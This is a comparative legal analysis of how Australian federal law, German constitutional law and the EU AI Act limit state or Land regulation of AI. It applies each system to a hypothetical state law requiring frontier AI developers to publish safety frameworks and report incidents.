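Under *Murphy v. NCAA*, the United States Congress may not order states to refrain from passing laws. Australia's Parliament is under a similar limit for a different reason. Each federal law needs enough connection to one of Parliament's listed powers, and none of those is a power over state legislatures. The High Court of Australia's list of key phrases for *Spence* includes "bare attempt to limit or exclude State power", which means a federal law that only bars states from legislating in an area.

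The Native Title Act case (1995) shows what Parliament may do instead. In 1992 the High Court had recognised native title, the rights that Indigenous Australians hold in land under their own laws and customs. Western Australia responded with an act that extinguished native title and replaced it with weaker rights. The federal Native Title Act, passed the same year as the state act, barred anyone from extinguishing native title except as the federal act allowed. Western Australia complained that this took away its power to legislate.

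The Court upheld almost all of the federal act and struck down the state one, as Pritchard (1995) reported in a case note. It read the federal provision as protecting a set of rights. The state's parliament could still pass any law, but section 109 would make a law inoperative if it cut into those rights. The federal act also went well beyond a simple ban, regulating native title in detail and setting out how states could lawfully affect it.

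Federal law can override state law only if it is within Parliament's powers, as *Spence* shows. Queensland had banned political donations from property developers. The federal Parliament then provided that people could make certain donations "despite any State or Territory electoral law", including money that a party might not spend on a federal election. Every other state and the ACT supported Queensland in court, according to the Australian Government Solicitor (2020). The High Court held by four votes to three that the provision went beyond Parliament's power over federal elections, because it protected gifts that might never be used for a federal campaign (High Court of Australia, 2019). The majority accepted that Parliament could have protected donations set aside for federal campaigns.

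So a clause that begins "despite any state law" can be valid if what it protects is closely connected to a federal power. Compare two possible federal AI laws:

- No state may make laws about AI safety.
- A corporation may develop and supply AI models despite any state law about AI safety.

The first is probably invalid, because it is about states and has no evident connection to corporations or communications. The second is probably valid, even if Parliament adds no safety rules of its own, because it gives a right directly to companies that Parliament can regulate. The US moratorium and its redraft differ in much the same way. The *Spence* majority's objection is easier to avoid here than it was for elections, because a right given to a corporation always concerns a corporation, whereas a donation may have nothing to do with a federal election. But the High Court has not ruled on a clause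 this broad with so little regulation attached, and some judges might see it as a disguised version of a bare attempt to limit state power.

### Clauses that preserve state law

Parliament can usually prevent arguments about the "field" by saying what it intends. In 1983 the High Court held that the federal Racial Discrimination Act was a complete statement of the law on its subject, so New South Wales could not use its own act against a hotel accused of refusing to serve Aboriginal customers. Parliament had not intended this, and within weeks it added a section saying that the federal act was not meant to exclude state laws that could operate alongside it.

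Parliament also tried to backdate the change so that earlier state proceedings would be valid. In 1984 the Court rejected the backdating by four votes to three. The majority held that section 109 had already made the state law inoperative for those years, and that an ordinary statute could not reverse this.

These clauses can be very specific. Federal rules for building work at airports, published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), preserve state laws on builders' registration and insurance, workplace safety and fire protection. But such a clause settles only what Parliament meant to cover. If a state law directly contradicts a federal duty, the federal duty still prevails.

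### Australian AI law in late 2026

In September 2024 the federal government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight. It dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relies instead on existing laws and regulators, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute. Parliament appears not to have passed a general AI act since then. The plan is a policy document, so, like President Trump's executive order, it cannot override a state law.

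Some federal statutes already cover particular uses of AI. From December 10, 2026, organisations covered by the federal Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people. Since 2024 it has been a federal crime to share sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. Both laws contain clauses that preserve state laws, so states can keep their own privacy rules and deepfake offences.

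The most ambitious state law is about AI at work. New South Wales amended its workplace safety act in February 2026 to cover "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* sets out the main changes. A business must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that these systems do not endanger its workers, including when software allocates their work. If union officials with entry permits suspect a breach, they will be able to require help inspecting a system after giving at least 48 hours' notice.

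*New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, an article in the state's law society journal, calls this Australia's first express workplace safety duty aimed at digital systems. The article describes risks including excessive workloads, surveillance and discriminatory decisions. Most of the changes were not yet in force in April 2026 because the state first had to publish guidelines on the inspection power.

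New South Wales's decision to put these rules in a safety act matters because the federal Fair Work Act, which replaced the Work Choices law, excludes state industrial relations laws for most private employers but expressly preserves state workplace safety laws. If the state had instead created a right to a maximum workload set by an industrial tribunal, employers would have had a strong argument under section 109. They may still argue that parts of the new act are really industrial relations law, particularly the rules on performance targets and the inspection power, which overlaps with federal rules on when union officials can enter workplaces.

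Australian governments often avoid such disputes by agreeing on shared text for their laws. Most states have based their workplace safety laws on a national model. Under the New South Wales act, the minister must review the new rules if Safe Work Australia, which is responsible for the model, develops equivalent ones. According to Shadow AI Watch, a website on workplace AI, Safe Work Australia is already examining whether the model should cover digital systems. A uniform law on frontier AI could come about in the same way, although each state would have to agree to it.

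### The test law with and without a federal AI act

If New South Wales passed the test law today, its framework and reporting duties would almost certainly both operate. A developer could comply with them without breaking the Privacy Act or federal consumer law, and neither statute is meant to be the only law on its subject.

The developer's other constitutional arguments are also weak. Section 92 of the constitution makes trade among the states "absolutely free", but since 1988 the High Court has read it mainly as a ban on protectionism, and the test law treats local and outside companies alike. Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, though its courts do protect political communication, which a report about stolen model weights would rarely involve. The state would, though, need some connection with the company it regulated, such as customers in New South Wales.

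If Parliament did pass an AI act, the result would depend on its wording.

| Federal law | State framework duty | State reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI act, as now | Operates | Operates |
| 30-day deadline for incident reports, with a clause preserving state law | Operates | Probably operates |
| 30-day deadline, as a complete statement of reporting duties | Probably operates | Inoperative |
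| Framework and reporting rules, both meant to be exclusive | Inoperative | Inoperative |
| A bare ban on state AI safety laws | Probably operates | Probably operates |
| A right for corporations to supply AI despite state safety laws | Probably inoperative | Probably inoperative |

The outcome in the second row is the hardest to predict. If thieves copy a model's weights on March 1, a 15-day state deadline requires the developer to report by March 16, while a 30-day federal deadline gives it until March 31. The developer can satisfy both by reporting by March 16. But if Parliament chose 30 days so that companies could investigate before telling anyone, the state would be taking away a right, as New South Wales did in *Cowburn*. A clause preserving state law makes that reading less likely. Parliament could remove the doubt by saying that states may set shorter deadlines.

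In the third row, the state could still require a framework, because the federal act would cover only reporting. But a developer might argue that Parliament had considered all of frontier safety and decided that incident reports were enough, which is how the High Court read the Marriage Act. That argument would be much stronger if the federal act were called a national framework for AI safety than if it were a short amendment to a cyber security statute.

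If the federal Parliament later repealed an exclusive AI act, the New South Wales duties would take effect again without a new vote in the state parliament, but only from then on. The state could not fine a developer for failing to report incidents while the federal act was in force, and the 1984 ruling suggests that the federal Parliament could not give the state that power afterwards.

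## How German federal law and EU law limit state AI rules

A German state law is void if the federal parliament had already fully regulated the subject when the state passed it. If parliament later repeals the federal law, the state has to legislate again, whereas an Australian state law overridden under section 109 of the constitution takes effect again once the conflicting federal law is repealed. The German states (Länder) and the federal government must also follow EU law. For AI, EU rules matter more than federal ones because the EU has a detailed AI law and the German parliament appears to have added little of its own on frontier models.

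### Who has the power to legislate

The rules on federal and state powers are in the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), the country's constitution. They lead a court through four questions:

1. Who has power over the subject? Under Article 70, the Länder may legislate on anything the Basic Law does not give to the federation. Article 73 lists exclusive federal subjects, such as defence and telecommunications. Article 74 lists concurrent ones, including civil law, employment law and the economy.
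2. If the subject is concurrent, has the federation used its power fully? Under Article 72(1), the Länder may legislate only "so long as and to the extent that" it has not.
3. Did the federation need to act? For ten concurrent subjects, including the economy and public welfare, Article 72(2) allows a federal law only if the national interest requires one. The law must be necessary to create equivalent living conditions across the country or to maintain legal or economic unity.
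4. May the Länder deviate? On a few subjects, such as hunting, nature protection and property tax, Article 72(3) lets them replace federal rules with their own. The later law prevails.

The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down a federal law that fails the necessity test. In 2013 the federal government began paying an allowance, later €150 a month, to parents who did not send their toddlers to public daycare. Hamburg challenged the law, and in 2015 the court struck it down because it was not necessary for equivalent living conditions or for legal or economic unity. A Land could still pay such an allowance itself, as Bavaria soon did.

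Under the right to deviate, a state law can displace a federal one, which is the opposite of preemption. Baden-Württemberg has replaced the federal formula for property tax with one based on the value of the land alone. If the federal parliament passed a new formula, it would displace Baden-Württemberg's, but the state could then pass another law and displace the federal formula. AI is not on the list of subjects open to deviation.

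### Why "federal law breaks state law" decides few cases

Article 31 of the Basic Law, usually translated as "federal law breaks state law", applies only when a federal law and a Land law are both valid and contradict each other. Usually one of the conflicting laws is already void because the legislature that passed it lacked the power to do so. If the federation has fully used a concurrent power, the Land has no power left to legislate, and its law is void regardless of Article 31. If the federation lacked the power, the federal law is void and the Land's law stands.

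Article 31 still matters for state constitutions. Hesse's constitution provided for the death penalty until voters removed the provision in 2018, but the provision had had no effect since the Basic Law abolished capital punishment in 1949. But the Constitutional Court's summary of its ruling on Berlin's rent law, the best-known recent dispute over a state law, does not mention Article 31.

### The Berlin rent cap

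Berlin's rent cap took effect in February 2020 and covered about 1.5 million flats. It froze rents at their June 18, 2019 level, limited what landlords could charge new tenants, and banned excessive rents under existing contracts. Flats first ready for occupation in 2014 or later were exempt.

The challenge came from 284 members of the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of the federal parliament, who belonged to the centre-right CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP. They made up about 40% of the chamber, and a quarter is enough to bring such a case. Two courts hearing disputes over the cap also asked the Constitutional Court whether it was valid.

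The Federal Constitutional Court's *Act Governing the Rent Cap for Residential Premises in Berlin is void* (2021) explains the reasoning:

1. Rent for private housing is part of civil law, because it concerns contracts between private parties. Civil law is a concurrent subject, and the federation does not have to show necessity.
2. Federal rent law was complete. The Civil Code regulated rents in detail and had no clause letting the Länder add rules of their own. Parliament had also passed four acts on the subject in the previous six years, readjusting the balance between tenants and landlords.
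3. Berlin's law addressed the same problem and forbade what federal law allowed. In areas with a housing shortage, federal law generally let a landlord charge a new tenant 110% of the local average. If the average was €10 per square metre, the landlord could ask for €11. Berlin's limit ignored location and could be much lower.
4. No other power supported the cap. A 2006 reform had transferred power over housing to the Länder, but that power did not include rent limits for unsubsidised flats.

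Under the federal rent limits, the Länder designate the areas with a housing shortage. The Court regarded this as carrying out a federal decision, not as permission to make a different one.

The Court held the whole act void from the start. According to Housing Rights Watch, a European network that campaigns on housing, landlords could therefore demand the unpaid difference in rent going back to February 2020. DW's *Berlin rent cap overturned by Germany's top court* (2021) reported that several thousand people demonstrated in Berlin on the day of the ruling. The Court did not decide whether rent caps were unfair to landlords, so the federal parliament might still be able to pass one.

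The ruling resembles an American finding of field preemption, but a German Land starts from a weaker position than an American state. The Court said the Basic Law contains no presumption in favour of the Länder. It also treated frequent amendment as evidence that parliament meant to regulate the subject completely. If the Bundestag passed a detailed law on frontier AI and kept revising it, a Land would struggle to argue that the law left gaps. The Bundestag could preserve state rules with an "opening clause", the German equivalent of a savings clause.

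### How the federal government can challenge a state law

The federal government can ask the Constitutional Court to void a state law even if it has harmed nobody and no company has sued. German lawyers call this abstract review. In 1958 Hamburg and Bremen passed laws to poll their residents on whether German forces should have nuclear weapons. The federal government applied to the Court, which suspended Hamburg's poll within weeks. In July the Court struck down both laws because defence is exclusively a federal matter.

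As with disallowance in Canada, the federal cabinet chooses which state law to challenge. But it must then persuade the judges with a legal argument, and cannot object merely that the law is unwise. The Land's law normally remains in force while the Court decides, and Berlin's rent cap lasted nearly fourteen months. A Land government can also use the same procedure against a federal law, as Hamburg did over the childcare allowance, whereas no Canadian province can disallow a federal act.

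Political alliances also affect whether the federal government uses this power. In 2020 the CDU/CSU shared the federal cabinet with the Social Democrats, who led Berlin's government. This may be why members of parliament, rather than the cabinet, challenged the rent cap.

Article 37 of the Basic Law provides a harsher measure. If the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the Länder governments, agrees, the federal government can compel a Land to fulfill its federal duties. No federal government has ever used this power.

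### The EU AI Act

EU law prevails over national law much as federal law prevails over state law, although the EU is not a federation. The AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without a national law to carry it out. According to its first recital, an introductory passage on the act's purpose, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation" (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A Bavarian law counts as a German one for EU purposes, so the same limit applies to the Länder.

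While a national law conflicts with EU law, courts and officials must not apply it, but the law is not void. This is closer to the Australian rule than to the German one. An ordinary German judge who thinks a recent Land statute violates the Basic Law has to refer it to a constitutional court, but if the statute conflicts with EU law, the judge can immediately refuse to apply it. A company may therefore find it easier to escape a Land's AI law through EU law than through the Basic Law.

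The AI Act leaves member states some choices:

- They may keep or introduce laws "more favourable to workers" on employers' use of AI, under a provision set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*.
- Police may use live facial recognition in public places only if national law expressly authorises it. A member state can refuse, or allow only some of the uses the act permits, as the European Commission's *Recital 37* explains.
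- The act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- Member states choose many of their own enforcement authorities and set some of the penalties.

The exception for workers is of limited use to the Länder because employment law is a concurrent subject in Germany, and federal law already regulates it heavily. The exception would let a member state pass rules like New South Wales's on software that allocates work. A Land could use it more safely for its own public employees than for staff at a private warehouse.

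It is unclear how completely the AI Act excludes national rules outside these exceptions. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, notes that the EU's choice of a regulation suggests full harmonisation, meaning that member states may not add stricter rules. But she thinks the act leaves member states too much room to strictly count as full harmonisation. The extent of the exclusion probably varies between parts of the act. The exclusion seems clearest for frontier models, where the EU has set the duties and decided who enforces them.

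### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026. It left the exception for workers unchanged. It confirmed that only the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models, and gave the Commission's AI Office more power over products that a company builds on its own models. A national authority that suspects one of these products breaks the rules can ask the AI Office to act. The office must say within four months whether it will, and must give reasons if it declines.

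The EU also postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The rules for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028. The delay did not apply to the duties on general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

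A Land that wants to regulate hiring software until the EU rules begin could argue that its law would not duplicate any EU duty during that time. A company would answer that the EU delayed the rules to spare businesses the cost of complying before the standards were ready, and that an earlier Land duty would defeat that purpose. The company's argument seems stronger, particularly since the AI Act's first recital covers restrictions on use in general. No court appears to have decided the question.

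The amendments also added a ban on AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A Land that wanted a ban like Minnesota's would find that the EU had already legislated on the subject.

### Notice and a standstill

An EU directive from 2015 requires member states to send the Commission drafts of technical rules for products, and of rules aimed specifically at online services, before adopting them. The member state must then wait three months while the Commission and other member states can comment. If one of them issues a "detailed opinion" that the draft would obstruct the EU's internal market, the wait grows to four months in total for rules on online services and six for most product rules. The wait can last a year or more if the EU is already legislating on the subject.

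The Commission cannot cancel the draft. Once the waiting period ends, the member state can adopt it, although it has to explain how it will respond to a detailed opinion. If the Commission still thinks the law is illegal, it must start infringement proceedings, which can take years and end in the EU's Court of Justice. The court can fine a member state that ignores its judgment. Under Germany's Basic Law, the level of government responsible for the violation would have to pay the fine.

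Failing to notify a rule has a more immediate consequence, because a court cannot then enforce it against a company. In 2013 Germany gave press publishers the right to stop search engines from using extracts of their articles without permission. When publishers sought payment from Google, the Court of Justice held in 2019 that Germany could not apply the rule, whatever its merits, because it had not given the required notification.

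The duty to notify covers state laws too. In 2020 the Länder notified the Commission of their joint media treaty, which requires social networks to ensure that automated accounts posing as people are labeled. The Commission doubted whether parts of the treaty could apply to companies based in other member states, but it sent comments rather than a detailed opinion. The treaty took effect that November.

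### Italy's AI law

Italy's experience shows how much influence the Commission can have without a veto. The government notified the Commission of its AI bill on August 2, 2024, and the Commission issued a detailed opinion on November 4, according to *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (Agrati, 2025). Agrati and Burelli, both EU law scholars in Milan, use an Italian parliamentary record to identify two targets of that opinion.

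The first was the bill's preference in public procurement for AI suppliers that kept "critical" data in Italian data centres. Burelli objected that the word "critical" was vague and that the preference favoured Italian sites over equally good ones in France or Germany.

The other target was a labelling rule for broadcasters and video platforms. Broadcasters would have had to show a visible mark with the letters "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI, at the beginning and end of any programme that AI had made or altered. The AI Act already requires companies to disclose certain AI-made content, but its rules are less prescriptive. Burelli argues that a national duty can be illegal even if it only repeats an EU rule, because the repetition hides where the rule comes from and may lead to different versions across Europe.

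The law firm ADVANT Nctm gives a different account. Its *Artificial intelligence bill first approval by the Senate* lists three objections: the bill departed from the AI Act's definitions, put excessive duties on professions, courts and healthcare, and relied on government agencies that were not independent enough to supervise AI. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same document, because the Commission can add less formal comments to a detailed opinion.

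Parliament changed the bill on most of these points:

| Original bill | After parliament's changes |
|---|---|
| Public bodies are to favour suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy | They may favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy |
| Broadcasters must mark AI-made programmes with "IA" | Deleted |
| Its own definition of an AI model | The AI Act's definition |
| Courts may use AI only to organise work and for legal research | Judges must make every decision on law, facts and evidence themselves |

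The law passed in September 2025, more than a year after Italy notified the bill. Agrati thinks even the softer preference for Italian data centres is hard to justify. Some senators had proposed extending the preference to data centres anywhere in the EU, which would have removed the discrimination between member states, but parliament kept the Italian preference. ADVANT Nctm also says in *Italy has its law on artificial intelligence* that critical issues remain.

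The Commission got Italy to remove the labelling rule without going to court. Colorado also gave way before any judge had ruled. The result was still a compromise because the preference remained. A government with a true veto could have refused the bill until the preference was gone too.

### Permission for stricter rules

A second EU procedure comes closer to a real veto. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national laws for the internal market, and the AI Act rests mainly on it. A member state that wants stricter rules than the harmonised ones can ask the Commission for permission, but the conditions depend on when it passed them:

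- To keep a rule that is older than the EU law, it must show a major need, such as protecting health, public security, the environment or the working environment.
- To introduce a new rule, it must have new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment. The rule must also address a problem that is specific to that member state and arose after the EU law.

The Commission has six months to approve or reject the request, and can sometimes take six more. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved under the treaty. In India, by contrast, an unanswered state bill stays blocked. The Commission must give reasons, and the member state can challenge its refusal in the EU courts.

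The Commission has used this power against a state law. In 2003 Austria asked it to approve a bill from the Land of Upper Austria that would have banned genetically modified crops and animals. The Commission refused because Upper Austria had shown neither new scientific evidence nor a problem specific to its area. Austria and Upper Austria took the case to the Court of Justice and lost in 2007. But the Commission approves some requests, and it has repeatedly let Denmark keep stricter limits on nitrites in meat.

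The request has to come from the member state, so a German Land would need the federal government to make it. If the federal government refused, the Land could argue that the refusal breached the federal government's constitutional duty to cooperate loyally with the Länder. That case would be hard to win if the federal government reasonably thought the request would fail.

### What the Länder can still regulate

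The Länder keep the most freedom where they control public services. In 2022, for example, Schleswig-Holstein passed a law on the use of AI in its public offices. The law requires agencies to be open about their AI systems and keep them under human control, and it lets people ask for a human to review a decision AI has made about them.

Burelli's reasoning could rule out even this kind of law. She thought Italy's original limits on AI in courts went too far because they covered systems that the AI Act does not classify as high-risk. By the same reasoning, a Land could not limit its own offices' use of AI tools that are not high-risk. That seems too strict to me, because the AI Act does not require anyone to use AI, and a government that tells its officials how to work is acting more like an employer than a market regulator.

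The Länder are mainly responsible for policing, so each can decide whether its police may analyse data with AI, as long as it respects fundamental rights. In 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police search and combine large amounts of personal data automatically. It accepted that such analysis could be lawful but found that the laws did not restrict it tightly enough. A Land can also decline to authorise live facial recognition for police work within its own powers, although federal law governs criminal investigations.

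Schools are another state responsibility, so a Land can decide whether pupils may use a chatbot for coursework and what teachers must learn about AI. It has less freedom to set technical requirements for the company that makes the chatbot, because those would regulate a product sold throughout the EU.

The Länder also have power over broadcasting, where the AI Act overlaps more directly with their rules. Italy's deleted labelling rule was an amendment to its broadcasting law. The German media treaty's labelling requirement for automated accounts might face a similar objection now that the AI Act has its own disclosure rules. The Länder could answer that their rule protects public debate and covers simple automated programs as well as AI.

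### The test law in Bavaria

If Bavaria passed the test law, a German court would probably treat it as a law about the economy, which is a concurrent subject. Without a complete federal law on frontier safety, Bavaria could still act. The duty to report incidents would be slightly more vulnerable than the duty to publish a framework, because federal cyber security law already makes many companies report serious attacks. A court might find that the federal law fully covers the theft of model weights from those companies, but not a model that deceives its developer.

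The federal parliament could close the gap with an exhaustive frontier AI law. It would have to show that the law is necessary, because the economy is one of the ten subjects that require this. That should not be hard, since sixteen sets of rules for the same model could plausibly threaten economic unity. The AI Act is the larger obstacle for both parliaments.

The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Every model above the test law's threshold would therefore also exceed the EU's. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days to report a serious cyber security breach. Since August 2026 the Commission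 has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher.

Bavaria's best argument is that a duty to publish a document does not restrict anyone from developing or selling a model. The AI Act does not require developers to publish a full safety framework, so Bavaria could say it was filling a gap. The developer would reply that the EU considered transparency and chose to send most of this information to the AI Office, and that Bavaria cannot set up its own enforcement when the Commission alone supervises these duties. I think the developer would very probably win. If Bavaria instead copied the EU's reporting duty exactly, Burelli's objection to repeating EU rules in national law would apply.

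The EU's 2000 directive on electronic commerce would also protect many American developers, because it generally leaves the regulation of an online service to the member state where the service is based. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general duties on platforms based in Ireland. OpenAI and Anthropic have European subsidiaries there, so Bavaria would struggle to enforce its law against services that those subsidiaries provide.

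Bavaria would have more room to regulate a model that a company trained in Munich and never offered in the EU. The AI Act excludes models put into service solely for scientific research, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and most of the Act's duties depend on a company putting a model on the EU market. If such a model escaped its developer's control, a Bavarian reporting duty might be the only one that applied. But a company that used the model to run its business could argue that the AI Act already covered the model.

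| Bavarian rule | Under the Basic Law today | Under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework for a model sold in the EU | Probably valid | Very probably inapplicable |
| Report incidents involving that model | Probably valid, with some overlap with cyber security law | Very probably inapplicable |
| The same duties for a research model never offered in the EU | Probably valid | Uncertain |
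| Human review of AI decisions in Bavarian offices | Valid | Probably allowed |

Bavaria could not save the first two rules with a request under Article 114. It had no such law before the AI Act, and to introduce one now it would have to show that an AI-caused catastrophe was an environmental or workplace problem specific to Germany.

Bavaria would also be wise to have the bill notified to the Commission. If the Commission received it on February 1, 2027, Bavaria could not adopt it before May, or before June if the Commission issued a detailed opinion and treated the bill as a rule on online services. If Bavaria passed it in March anyway, a developer could ignore both duties, and a German court would have to refuse to enforce them whether or not the AI Act allowed them.
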